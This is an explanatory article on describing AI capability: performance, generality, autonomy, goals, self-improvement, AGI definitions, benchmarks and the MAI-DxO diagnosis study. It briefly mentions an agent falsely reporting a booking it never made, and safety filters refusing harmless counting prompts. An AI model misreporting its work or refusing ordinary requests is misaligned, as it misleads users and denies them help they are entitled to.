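# How to describe an AI system's capability: performance, generality, autonomy, goals, self-improvement and superintelligence

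## The separate properties behind the word "capability"

The capability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is what the system can do. Adjectives used to describe it, such as "general", "autonomous" and "superintelligent", name different properties, though researchers, companies and journalists often treat them as points on a single scale. A system can have a great deal of one property and almost none of another, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

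These properties can be distinguished even in an ordinary errand. A traveller asks an AI agent, roughly a program that uses an AI model to take actions in other software, to book a three-day trip to Lisbon for under 900 euros. The agent takes about a dozen steps, which include reading the traveller's calendar, searching for flights, comparing hotels, dropping one that has no free rooms, filling in the passport details and paying, and then reports success.

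The traveller now knows at most that this system completed this errand once, and only if they have checked the airline's records. The AI company Anthropic, in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), distinguishes the transcript, the record of everything an agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the state of things afterwards. An agent can end its transcript by saying it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

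### Six properties, one errand

Even if the reservation exists, the AI agent may have paid 200 euros more than an experienced travel agent would have, and 100 euros less than the traveller would have paid alone. **Performance** is how well a system does a given task, usually in comparison with a stated group of people. Whether a result counts as good can depend on which group is chosen. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) compare systems only with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would judge a system's English writing against people who are literate and fluent in English.

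**Generality** is the range of tasks that a system does at a stated level of performance, including tasks that are new to it. Even a hundred bookings would test only one task, and would provide very little evidence of whether the agent can draft a contract. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), the science writer George Musser shows that generality and performance are independent by contrasting pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate.

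The errand does give some direct evidence of **task execution**, the ability to complete a given, finite task that takes a sequence of actions. A system that knows more about air fares than any travel agent and is good at each separate step may still fail to finish, because, as Anthropic points out, an agent's mistakes can spread and compound. If an agent gets each of twelve steps right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent and it cannot repair them, it finishes the whole errand only about 54% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes about 89% of the time.

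**Autonomy** is how much people leave a system to decide and do without their direction or approval. If two travellers use the same agent, and one approves each of its twelve steps while the other lets it run unattended, the agent has more autonomy in the second case. It may take exactly the same steps in both, so a list of the steps wouldn't show the difference. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. An agent with excellent test scores still acts with low autonomy if it has to consult its user before each action. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, an assessment of what an agent can do informs the choice of how much to allow it but does not settle that choice. This seems right, because few people would leave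 an agent unattended if it failed half the time, but many would still supervise one that almost never failed.

The **source of goals** is whether people give a system its final aims or the system adopts them for itself. The traveller chose Lisbon, and the agent's choice to search for flights before hotels was only a step towards that aim. Today's agents usually get their final aims from people. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe agents as pursuing goals that users often specify in plain language. Much of the confusion about where goals come from is due to the word "autonomy". *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute* (2007) distinguishes two uses of the word in research on artificial agents. In one, an autonomous agent can generate its own goals. In the other, an agent is more autonomous the less it depends on others. An agent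 that works through a queue of travel requests all night with nobody watching has considerable autonomy in the second sense but none in the first.

The last property is **self-improvement**, AI work that makes AI systems more capable. It is recursive when each improvement speeds the next. An agent that wrote better code for training the next model would be contributing to self-improvement, while one that booked a flight would not. The coding agent would be contributing even if engineers had assigned the job and approved every line, leaving it little autonomy and no goals of its own.

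Superintelligence combines performance far above the human level with generality across nearly all cognitive tasks, so it is not a separate property. The singularity is a supposed turning point in history caused by runaway technical progress, so no test of a single system could establish it.

### Models, harnesses, agents and benchmarks

The system that booked the trip is built around a **model**, a program that has learned from data to turn inputs into outputs. A language model's inputs and outputs are both text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, explains that a model on its own answers one prompt and stops, with no memory between calls. Given the Lisbon request, it could write a sensible itinerary or a line of text asking for a flight search, but nothing would then run the search or book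 the trip.

The **harness** is the software around the model that acts on the model's output. It passes the search request to a flight-search tool, feeds the results back, keeps notes, calls the model again and controls when the process stops. Some engineers reserve "harness" for this loop and use "scaffold" for the instructions, tool descriptions and memory the model uses. In the broad usage, which Hugging Face also records, the harness is everything except the model, and an **agent** is a model plus a harness.

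A **system** is what people use and judge. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. In the Lisbon example, the credit therefore belongs to a combination of parts. Changing the harness can change the result a great deal even when the model stays the same. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) tested agents that had to work out how to select data. They produced only plans with a weak scaffold, but valid, usable selection policies with a strong one. A heavily scripted scaffold can also raise performance while leaving the agent less of the method to discover, so a better score may partly reflect the skill of whoever wrote the script.

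Nobody has settled what else the word "agent" implies. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) uses five components: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents already on the market, notes that existing definitions tend to stress autonomy, goal-directedness and long, complex tasks, but doesn't choose among them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that plans, adapts over many steps and acts on its environment "with little to no human oversight". By that definition, the software that worked while one traveller was at lunch is an agent, but the same software supervised by the other traveller probably isn't. Feng and colleagues define an agent more broadly, as a software system containing one or more models that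 operates in an environment and takes actions within it. Their definition is better for measuring autonomy because it doesn't assume how autonomous an agent is. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) finds that every definition of an AI agent includes autonomy, but that there is no standard way to classify or measure it.

A **benchmark** is a shared test. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) defines it as a set of test data and a way of scoring, which a community of researchers takes to represent some task or ability and uses to compare models. A benchmark for trip booking might consist of 200 requests, a simulated airline and a rule that counts the correct reservations. The score measures performance on those 200 requests, and researchers infer the model's ability to book trips from it. The scoring rule can also be wrong. Anthropic reports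 that its model Claude Opus 4.5, working on a flight-booking problem in a benchmark called τ²-bench, found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the user better than the expected answer, but the benchmark counted this as a failure.

### Where "artificial general intelligence" came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Mark Gubrud, 1997), a paper about arms races. Gubrud worried that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would upset the military balance between states. He defined AGI as AI that equals or outdoes the human brain "in complexity and speed", can take in general knowledge and reason with it, and could serve in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples were running a mine or a factory, piloting an aircraft and planning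 a battle. He added that such systems need not be modelled on the brain or be conscious.

Gubrud separated several properties that later writers treated as one. He warned of a war machine that runs itself and that commanders can order into action "without delay or resistance". Such a machine has a great deal of autonomy in carrying out orders, but people still set its aims. His definition also leaves out self-improvement. He later says it becomes likely once AI reaches human-equivalent reasoning, and links it to Vernor Vinge's "technological singularity", which Gubrud describes as an acceleration of technical progress towards a horizon that nobody can see past.

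The term did not spread from there. Ben Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (2011), recalls that "in 2002 or so" he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable, human-level AI, under the provisional title "Real AI". Goertzel thought that title too controversial and emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". The book came out in 2005, and Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years after adopting the phrase. (Morris and colleagues, with Legg among them, date the episode to 2001.)

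The main rival term was "strong AI". Goertzel disliked it because it implied that existing systems were "weak", which was unfair to a chess computer as strong as Deep Blue. He also objected that philosophers already used it for John Searle's question of whether a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. He had doubts about "general" too, because no real intelligence is totally general, though some are more general than others. Elsewhere, he had given a formal definition that separates the generality of an intelligence from its degree.

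Legg and Goertzel used "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Morris and colleagues note that this definition doesn't specify which tasks or which people. Legg has since adopted a graded scale. According to The Decoder's article *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, the scale starts with "minimal AGI", which can do what most people can do, then moves to full AGI, which covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements, and ends with superintelligence.

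### What the well-known definitions tie together

The most influential definition is probably the one in OpenAI's charter (2018), where AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This combines autonomy, performance and breadth, and measures breadth in economic terms. Imagine a system that outperforms people at nearly every paid job, in a country whose law requires a human signature on each of its decisions. On a strict reading, it isn't highly autonomous, so it isn't AGI. If the legislature repealed the law, the system would become AGI without any change to its code. A reader could avoid this by taking "autonomous" to mean "able to work unsupervised", but the charter does not say so, and OpenAI's founders have not been strict about the word. *The OpenAI Mission* (2019), by Brockman and Sutskever, gives the same definition with "automated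 systems" in place of "highly autonomous systems", which is a weaker requirement, since even a dishwasher is automated.

Morris and colleagues object to the economic clause because some abilities, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined price. They also object that a system produces economic value only once somebody deploys it, and legal, ethical or social obstacles can keep a capable system out of use.

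Murray Shanahan's definition, in his 2015 book *The Technological Singularity*, depends on the ability to learn. He describes AGI as AI that isn't specialised for particular tasks but "can learn to perform" as wide a range of them as a person can. A system trained on every job that people now do, but unable to learn anything more, could satisfy the charter but would fail Shanahan's test. The reverse is true of a new system that learns quickly but hasn't yet learned those jobs. The ability to learn belongs under generality, as the part that concerns new tasks, and counting the tasks a system can already do doesn't measure it.

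Gubrud's comparison to the human brain involves another kind of property, because complexity and speed describe a machine's internal workings, not what it can do. Morris and colleagues argue that brain-like processes are unnecessary, citing the success of today's language-model designs, which don't depend on learning the way people do. Their criticism is partly fair to the "complexity and speed" clause, but Gubrud had already partly conceded the point in his next sentence.

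Mustafa Suleyman's term "artificial capable intelligence" emphasizes task execution. He proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could make $1 million within several months. Success would require a long chain of actions and, presumably, considerable freedom to act, but it would only be evidence of capability in one line of work. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of the time were already AGI, based on generality alone. Morris and colleagues reply that generality must be combined with a measure of performance, because a model that can attempt any piece of mathematics but isn't reliably right does not yet do enough to count as AGI.

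The differences between the companies' definitions may not be accidental. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) compare OpenAI's "economically valuable work" with Google's "most cognitive tasks" and Microsoft's "all tasks". They call such definitions political instruments that shape what outsiders measure and which problems a company can postpone. Whatever the motives, these differences mean that two people can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Morris and colleagues address this by grading performance and generality in a matrix and rating autonomy separately. Goals and self-improvement also need to be assessed separately, which leaves six questions to ask about any claim about a system.

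| Property | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Performance | How well does the system do a given task, and compared with whom? |
| Generality | How wide a range of tasks does it do at that level, including new ones? |
| Task execution | Can it carry a given task through many steps to the end? |
| Autonomy | How much do people leave it to decide and do without direction or approval? |
| Source of goals | Who or what set its final aims? |
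| Self-improvement | Does its work make AI systems more capable, and does each gain speed the next? |

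## Fixing what is being judged and rating its performance

Before rating how well an AI system does a task, evaluators have to decide what counts as the system, which people to compare it with and what tools each side may use. They also have to decide how many attempts the system gets and whether to rate its ability in a test or in everyday use. Published scores often leave one or two of these choices unstated, and the same system can look brilliant or mediocre depending on what the reader assumes.

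### What counts as the system

The narrowest choice is to judge a model on its own. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models this way, without web search or the ability to run code, so that the results would reflect the model and not the software around it. Testers must still decide how much "thinking" to allow before an answer, because many models can do more or less of it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 63.1% on the study's main measure at low effort but 80.5% at high effort. A score for Gemini 4 Carbon therefore means little unless the computing budget is reported with it.

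Most people use a model inside a harness, and scores on some tests, such as the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, depend heavily on the harness. Developers can also run several agents as a team. Measuring a team is reasonable, but its score doesn't show what one agent could do, and a fair description would include the number of agents and their cost. Some models are available only to their developers. OpenAI has an internal model stronger than the released GPT-6 Astra, so what OpenAI's AI can do depends on which of the two is meant, and outsiders can test only Astra.

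Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people an AI system is compared with should also be allowed tools, including AI tools, and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. They give the example of self-driving cars. Drivers already have electronic safety aids, so a comparison with a driver who has none wouldn't show very well whether the new car would make the roads safer. The same reasoning applies to most office work. Comparing accounting software with an accountant who has no spreadsheet makes sense only for someone who wants to compare unaided minds, which few buyers of the software want to do.

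### Six principles for a definition

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine existing definitions of AGI or closely related concepts and derived six principles that they think any definition of AGI should follow. Most of these principles also help with narrower claims about performance.

1. Judge what a system can do, not how it does it. This rules out consciousness, feelings and human-like thinking as requirements. Scientists have no agreed way to detect consciousness in a machine, so a definition that required it would be impractical anyway.
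2. Require both generality and performance. This rules out a chess program that beats every human player, as well as the claim that generality alone made the language models of 2023 AGI.
3. Require cognitive tasks but not physical ones. This rules out making it a condition that an AGI can cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had proposed as one of five tests. The cognitive tasks must include "metacognitive" ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.
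4. Count what a system could do, even if nobody has deployed it. This rules out definitions that wait until AI has replaced some share of the workforce.
5. Test with tasks that people value in real life, a quality that researchers call ecological validity. This counts against tests that researchers choose mainly because a computer can mark them.
6. Describe levels along the way, not a single finishing line. This rules out a plain yes or no.

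Ignoring deployment is in some tension with insisting on realistic tasks, as an example from Morris and colleagues shows. They rate DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2022, as "Expert", the third of their five levels for AI. But they say it may be only "Competent" in practice, one level lower, because most users found it too hard to write the prompts that produced its best images. Skilled prompt writers were selling prompts on a marketplace called PromptBase.

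The right level depends on who is asking. An illustrator who wants to know what the technology makes possible needs the higher rating, while a firm about to give the program to 500 untrained employees needs the lower one. Morris and colleagues conclude that benchmarks should approximate deployed rather than idealised performance. This fits their principle about deployment only if that principle is read narrowly, to mean that a system need not have been released to be rated. The people using the system in the test should still be the sort who would use it once released.

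### Percentile levels and the people behind them

The levels are mostly defined by percentiles. A system at the 90th percentile does better than 90% of the people in the comparison group. Level 0, below the five levels, is for software that isn't AI, such as a calculator.

| Level | Standard | Narrow systems that Morris and colleagues place there |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
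| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammar checkers such as Grammarly |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | The chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

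The rating depends heavily on who counts as "skilled." Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, of whom 100 can read Portuguese, and ten of those 100 translate contracts for a living. An AI system that scores 70 out of 100 on a test of translating Portuguese contracts outscores all 900 adults who can't read the language and 60 of the 100 who can, including only one of the ten professionals.

The same translations get different ratings depending on the comparison group. Among the whole town, the system is at the 96th percentile, which would make it Expert. Among the people who read Portuguese, it is at the 60th percentile, so it is only Competent. Among the professionals, it is at the 10th percentile, so it rates no higher than Emerging.

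The rule about skilled adults usefully excludes the comparison with the whole town, since any program that can translate Portuguese at all would beat most people on Earth. But the rule doesn't settle whether the relevant skill is reading Portuguese or translating contracts. Morris and colleagues' example of English writing suggests the broader group, those who can read Portuguese. However, a law firm deciding whether to keep its translators needs to know how the system compares with them.

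Morris and colleagues don't always keep to their own rule of comparing a system with people who have the relevant skill. They rate DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw. Most people can't draw well, so this compares the system with the general population. A comparison with people who can draw would need different evidence and might well lead to a lower rating.

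The top level largely avoids the problem, because a system that beats everybody also beats everyone in any smaller group. But "everybody" usually means people working individually. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes superintelligence as exceeding large organisations of people, a much harder standard than beating the best individual.

### A diagnostic system against generalist doctors

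In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared doctors with its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system was right 83% of the time on very hard cases, while generalist physicians were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

In *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, the system starts with a short case summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis. On each turn, it asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. A "gatekeeper" program answers each request from the full case file. If the file has no result for a test the system orders, the gatekeeper generates a realistic one, presumably so that a missing result doesn't serve as a hint. When the system commits to a diagnosis, a "judge" program scores it from 1 to 5 against the true one, and a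 4 or 5 counts as correct. The benchmark also tracks what the tests would have cost.

This exercise is more realistic than the multiple-choice exams researchers usually use to compare medical AI with doctors. *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (Lapid, 2026) quotes Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit: "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary."

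The choice of opponents is more awkward. The test used more than 300 hard, highly unusual cases from a series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctors were general physicians who could use textbooks and the internet, but as Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) points out, they weren't specialists working together. In a hospital, a generalist with a patient this puzzling would normally call in a specialist. MAI-DxO simulates a panel of clinical experts who confer about the case, while the generalists had no panel of their own.

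The hard cases therefore support the claim that MAI-DxO is better than a typical generalist at diagnosing rare and confusing illnesses from a written file. They don't show that it is better than doctors in general, let alone that it is the "medical superintelligence" of Microsoft's title. Most adults skilled at diagnosing an obscure disease are specialists in that kind of disease, and Microsoft did not report how they would have done. The emergency cases are probably the fairer comparison, because they are closer to what a generalist expects to see. On those, the system's lead is 33 percentage points, compared with 47 on the hard cases.

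These averages are also hard to convert into one of Morris and colleagues' levels. No doctor can score below zero, so if the doctors averaged 36% and each counted equally, at most 43% of them (36 divided by 83) can have reached the system's 83%. The system must then have beaten at least 57% of them on the hard cases, which makes it at least Competent among generalists. On the emergency cases, the same calculation shows only that it beat at least 41% of them, which isn't enough to establish that it was Competent. The real percentiles are probably much higher, but calculating them would require the individual doctors' scores.

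Comparing the study with an earlier version shows how much the tools can matter. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, announced that MAI-DxO had solved up to 85% of the journal's cases, over four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. Those 21 physicians scored 19.9%, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, and had to work without search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI. In the 2026 study, the system scored about the same, but the doctors could use reference materials and scored 36%, which reduced the system's lead to about 2.3 to one. The reference materials probably explain at least part of the change, though the two groups of doctors may also have differed in other ways.

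Begeek's *DxO : l'IA de Microsoft affiche des résultats prometteurs pour le diagnostic médical* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO's results depend heavily on the AI model inside it, and that the software coordinating the panel adds only limited gains in emergency cases. If so, much of the 80% is due to the model, and a hospital might get most of the benefit in such cases without Microsoft's coordinating software.

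None of this shows how patients would fare. Microsoft's researchers next plan to work with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to test how well the tool can triage patients in emergency waiting rooms. Triage means deciding who needs care most urgently, which is a different task from naming a rare disease, so a good result wouldn't directly confirm the 83%.

### Average, ceiling and floor

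Microsoft's percentages are averages over many cases. A system that averages 96% might fail on the same 4% of tasks every time, or it might fail on any task about one time in 25. Users can learn to avoid tasks that always fail, but they can do much less about errors that could occur on any task.

Kelly and colleagues built Humanity's First Exam to measure this. It has 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Slightly more than half include an image. The researchers kept a question only if at least one of several leading models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture, but not the logic. Each model answered every prompt six times.

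Suppose a model answers a prompt correctly on five of its six tries. Its average is 5/6, or 83%, which is the kind of figure that companies usually publish. Its **ceiling** is the chance that at least one of four tries, drawn from the six, is correct. Since only one of the six was wrong, this is 100%. Its **floor** is the chance that all four are correct. There are 15 ways to choose four tries out of six, and only five of them leave out the wrong one, so the floor is 5/15, or 33%. In general, with *c* correct answers in *n* tries, and C(*n*, 4) standing for the number of ways to choose four of them:

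- average = *c* / *n*
- ceiling = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, 4) / C(*n*, 4)
- floor = C(*c*, 4) / C(*n*, 4)

The study's main measure, the family floor, is stricter still. It is the product of the floors of all four prompts in a family, which gives the chance that all 16 answers are correct. A model that was always right on three of the prompts but wrong once in six tries on the fourth would have an average of 96% but a family floor of 33%. The family ceiling is the chance that at least one of the 16 answers is correct.

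| Model | Average | Family ceiling | Family floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The five best models averaged between 96% and 98% on a single try. All had a family ceiling of 100%, but their family floors averaged 86%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's ceiling is almost as high as GPT-6.2 Astra's, but its floor is about a fifth as high.

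Some of the drop is arithmetic, because 16 successes are harder to get than one. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had fallen at random, its average of 97.8% would have meant a family floor of about 70%. Its actual floor was 92.4%, because its errors tended to fall on the same few prompts. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model never got right and half from prompts that it got right only sometimes. The failures didn't look much like missing skills, because a model that failed one prompt usually got the other three in the family right. Among the 12 best models, most of the families with any failure had only one troublesome prompt.

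Four people answered each original prompt once, with pen and paper, and were right 90.8% of the time. The best models averaged higher, so the results don't show that the models are less reliable than people. The researchers dropped questions that fewer than three of the four people could answer, which raised the human score from 80.3%. They also favored questions that earlier models had got wrong, which probably lowered the newer models' scores.

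Nobody has measured a human floor to compare with the models' 86%, which would require asking people the same questions repeatedly. If a person had a 90.8% chance of answering each prompt correctly, and their errors were independent, they would get 16 out of 16 only about 21% of the time. Real people's errors aren't independent, so the true figure could be much higher.

The three measures suit different uses. The ceiling is a good guide when answers are easy to check, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can verify, because the user can discard the failures. For an agent that books and pays for trips unsupervised, the floor matters much more. The average is most useful to somebody who will use a system thousands of times and can tolerate occasional mistakes.

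Evaluators must also decide how to score refusals. Safety filters blocked Claude Opus 5.5's answers on 1.6% of its tries, and Kelly and colleagues counted these as failures, which lowered its family floor from 67.4% to 63.0%. This is right from the user's point of view, since someone who wants coffee mugs counted gets no help from a refusal. But it mixes what the model can do with what its developer lets it do, so someone interested only in ability would use the 67.4% figure.

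### Scales with no people on them

Researchers can also rate AI systems purely by comparing them with one another. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI publishes, combines results from many benchmarks into a single number for each model. No single benchmark can distinguish all models, because old models score close to zero on new benchmarks and new models score close to 100% on old ones. But if one model has been tested on benchmarks X and Y, and another on Y and Z, their results on Y link the two models. With enough of these overlaps, researchers can put every model and benchmark on one scale. Genewein and colleagues call this kind of method "benchmark stitching" and consider it a sound basis for projecting how capability will grow.

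The method behind the index gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*. It then looks for the values that best fit the known scores, using the formula

expected score = *S*(*a* × (*C* − *D*))

where *S* is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100%. When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Only the difference between *C* and *D* matters. Adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the zero point is a convention, as it is for temperatures in Celsius. The size of a point is a convention too.

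A scale like this can rank models that never took the same test and show whether progress is speeding up, and it keeps working after models master any one benchmark. If one model is at 160 and another at 150, the first will probably do better across the benchmarks in the index. But neither number gives a percentile among skilled adults or shows that a model has passed the human level, because no people are on the scale. Epoch AI could add people by having them take the same benchmarks, but it would then have to choose which people to test, as in the Portuguese example.

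A ten-point gap also has no fixed practical value. It might separate a useless assistant from a useful one in one part of the scale and hardly be noticeable in another. Because each model gets only one number, a model that is superb at mathematics and poor at reading images can score the same as one that is fairly good at both.

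## Measuring generality

Nobody has a list of all the cognitive tasks people can do, so researchers can't measure a system's generality by testing it on all of them. Some choose a sample of tasks and count how many the system does well enough. Others test a fixed set of mental abilities that supposedly underlie most tasks, or give the system something unfamiliar and see how quickly it learns. These methods can give very different results for the same system.

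### Coverage and the Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues arrange their levels in a matrix whose rows are performance levels, from Emerging to Superhuman. The two columns separate narrow systems, which do a clearly defined task or set of tasks, from general systems, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most tasks. For example, a "Competent AGI" does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and may be Expert or Superhuman on some.

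When Morris and colleagues applied this rule in September 2023, they rated leading language models such as ChatGPT Competent at short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. They therefore classed the models as "Emerging AGI" and listed no system as Competent AGI. These ratings are now three years old and don't cover current systems.

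The matrix helps sort out disagreements about whether AGI has arrived. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that the models of 2023 were already AGI fits the Emerging row. The definitions of Legg, Shanahan and Suleyman fit Competent, and the one in OpenAI's charter is closer to Exceptional. Two people who disagree may therefore have the same opinion of a system but be using different rows to define AGI.

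The rule is hard to apply, though, because Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks belong on the list, what share counts as "most", or whether any are required.

Suppose an evaluator's list has ten tasks, one of which is programming, and a system is Competent at programming and three others. Four out of ten isn't most, so the system remains Emerging. The evaluator then splits programming into five tasks, one per language, and the system is Competent at all five. It now passes eight of 14 tasks, or 57%, and becomes a Competent AGI although the system itself hasn't changed. If "most" meant 80%, it would still be Emerging.

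The rule also sets no minimum standard for the remaining tasks, so the system in the example could be useless at the other six and keep its rating. Morris and colleagues' principle about metacognitive tasks suggests that at least learning new skills should be required, but a rule based only on "most tasks" doesn't require it.

"Levels of AGI" acknowledges that a good list of test tasks is hard to write. It discusses five tests proposed by Gary Marcus, which include understanding a film and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs. It says that failing some of them may show that a system isn't AGI, but passing all five might not be enough to show that it is. The paper also asks developers to publish the mixture of levels behind a rating, partly for safety. A system that becomes good at chemical engineering before it becomes good at ethical reasoning could be dangerous, and a single overall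 level would hide this.

Coverage is useful because it measures performance on tasks people want done. Knowing that a system is Competent at 70% of the tasks in an office helps an employer, provided that the list of tasks fairly represents the office's work. But a list can include only tasks that somebody thought of, and a system can pass all of them because its developer trained it on each one.

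### Ten abilities from human psychology

Psychologists can't test a child on every task in life either, so they give short tests that should predict how the child will do on the others. The dominant account of what such tests measure is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. It comes from more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering a sequence of digits, at the bottom.

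*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses this theory to turn an informal definition into a score. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes ten abilities from the theory, gives each a weight of 10%, and measures them with adapted versions of the tests that psychologists use on people. A system that passes every test scores 100%, which counts as AGI.

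| Ability | What the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, finding rules, planning, working out what others think | 0% | 7% |
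| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from recent experience | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and without making things up | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding, reasoning about and producing images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, musical judgement | 0% | 6% |
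| Speed | Doing simple cognitive tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The rows are out of date, since OpenAI has released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 since then, but they show what a profile adds to a total score. GPT-5 more than doubled GPT-4's score, with most of the gain in reasoning, mathematics and hearing, but made no progress on storing new memories. The tests for that ability include recalling the gist of a film and applying a user's corrections later without a reminder. A person who worked with GPT-5 every day would soon have noticed this weakness, which a mathematics exam would not have revealed.

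Hendrycks and colleagues test such basic abilities separately because a system can often complete a broad task by using one strength to make up for a weakness elsewhere, which is harder to do on a narrow test. The models could solve only about half of these tests, many of them simple for people, despite impressive results on difficult benchmarks.

The framework specifies what to test and gives examples, but it has no fixed set of questions. General knowledge, for instance, consists of five parts worth 2% each, with questions ranging from what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete to the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule. Anyone can assess a system by hand and substitute better tests as they appear. Developers therefore can't train a model on the exact questions, but two careful assessors may well reach different totals.

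Hendrycks and colleagues compare an AI system with one educated person, not with the combined knowledge of every specialist. A system could therefore score 100% and still know less about tax law than a tax lawyer. They also say that their score doesn't directly predict how much work AI will automate.

### How an average can hide a zero

Fourati (2025) objects in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that adding up ability scores lets excellence in one ability compensate for complete failure in another. In people, abilities depend on each other. Reasoning needs working memory, for instance, and learning needs durable long-term memory. If the same is true of machines, the weakest ability may limit what the whole system can do, and the average won't show it. A total of 57% would then not necessarily mean that a system is a little over halfway to AGI.

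Fourati's remedy is to use the generalised mean, a formula with an adjustable strictness:

M = ((1/n) Σ sᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

Here *n* is the number of abilities, *sᵢ* is the score on ability *i*, and *p* sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. The formula raises each score to the power *p*, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/*p*. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more, and as *p* goes towards minus infinity, only the lowest score matters. The formula is undefined at *p* = 0, so mathematicians use its limit there, the geometric mean. With ten abilities, this is the tenth root of the product of all ten scores.

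GPT-5's scores, converted so that each ability runs from 0 to 100%, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. They add up to 570, so the ordinary average is 57%. But multiplying them gives zero, because memory storage is zero, and the tenth root of zero is zero. Replacing that one score with 1% changes the result completely:

| Value of *p* | Type of mean | Memory storage at 0% | Memory storage at 1% |
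|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic (the ordinary average) | 57% | 57% |
| 0.5 | Between arithmetic and geometric | 49% | 50% |
| 0 | Geometric | 0% | 39% |
| −1 | Harmonic | 0% | 9% |

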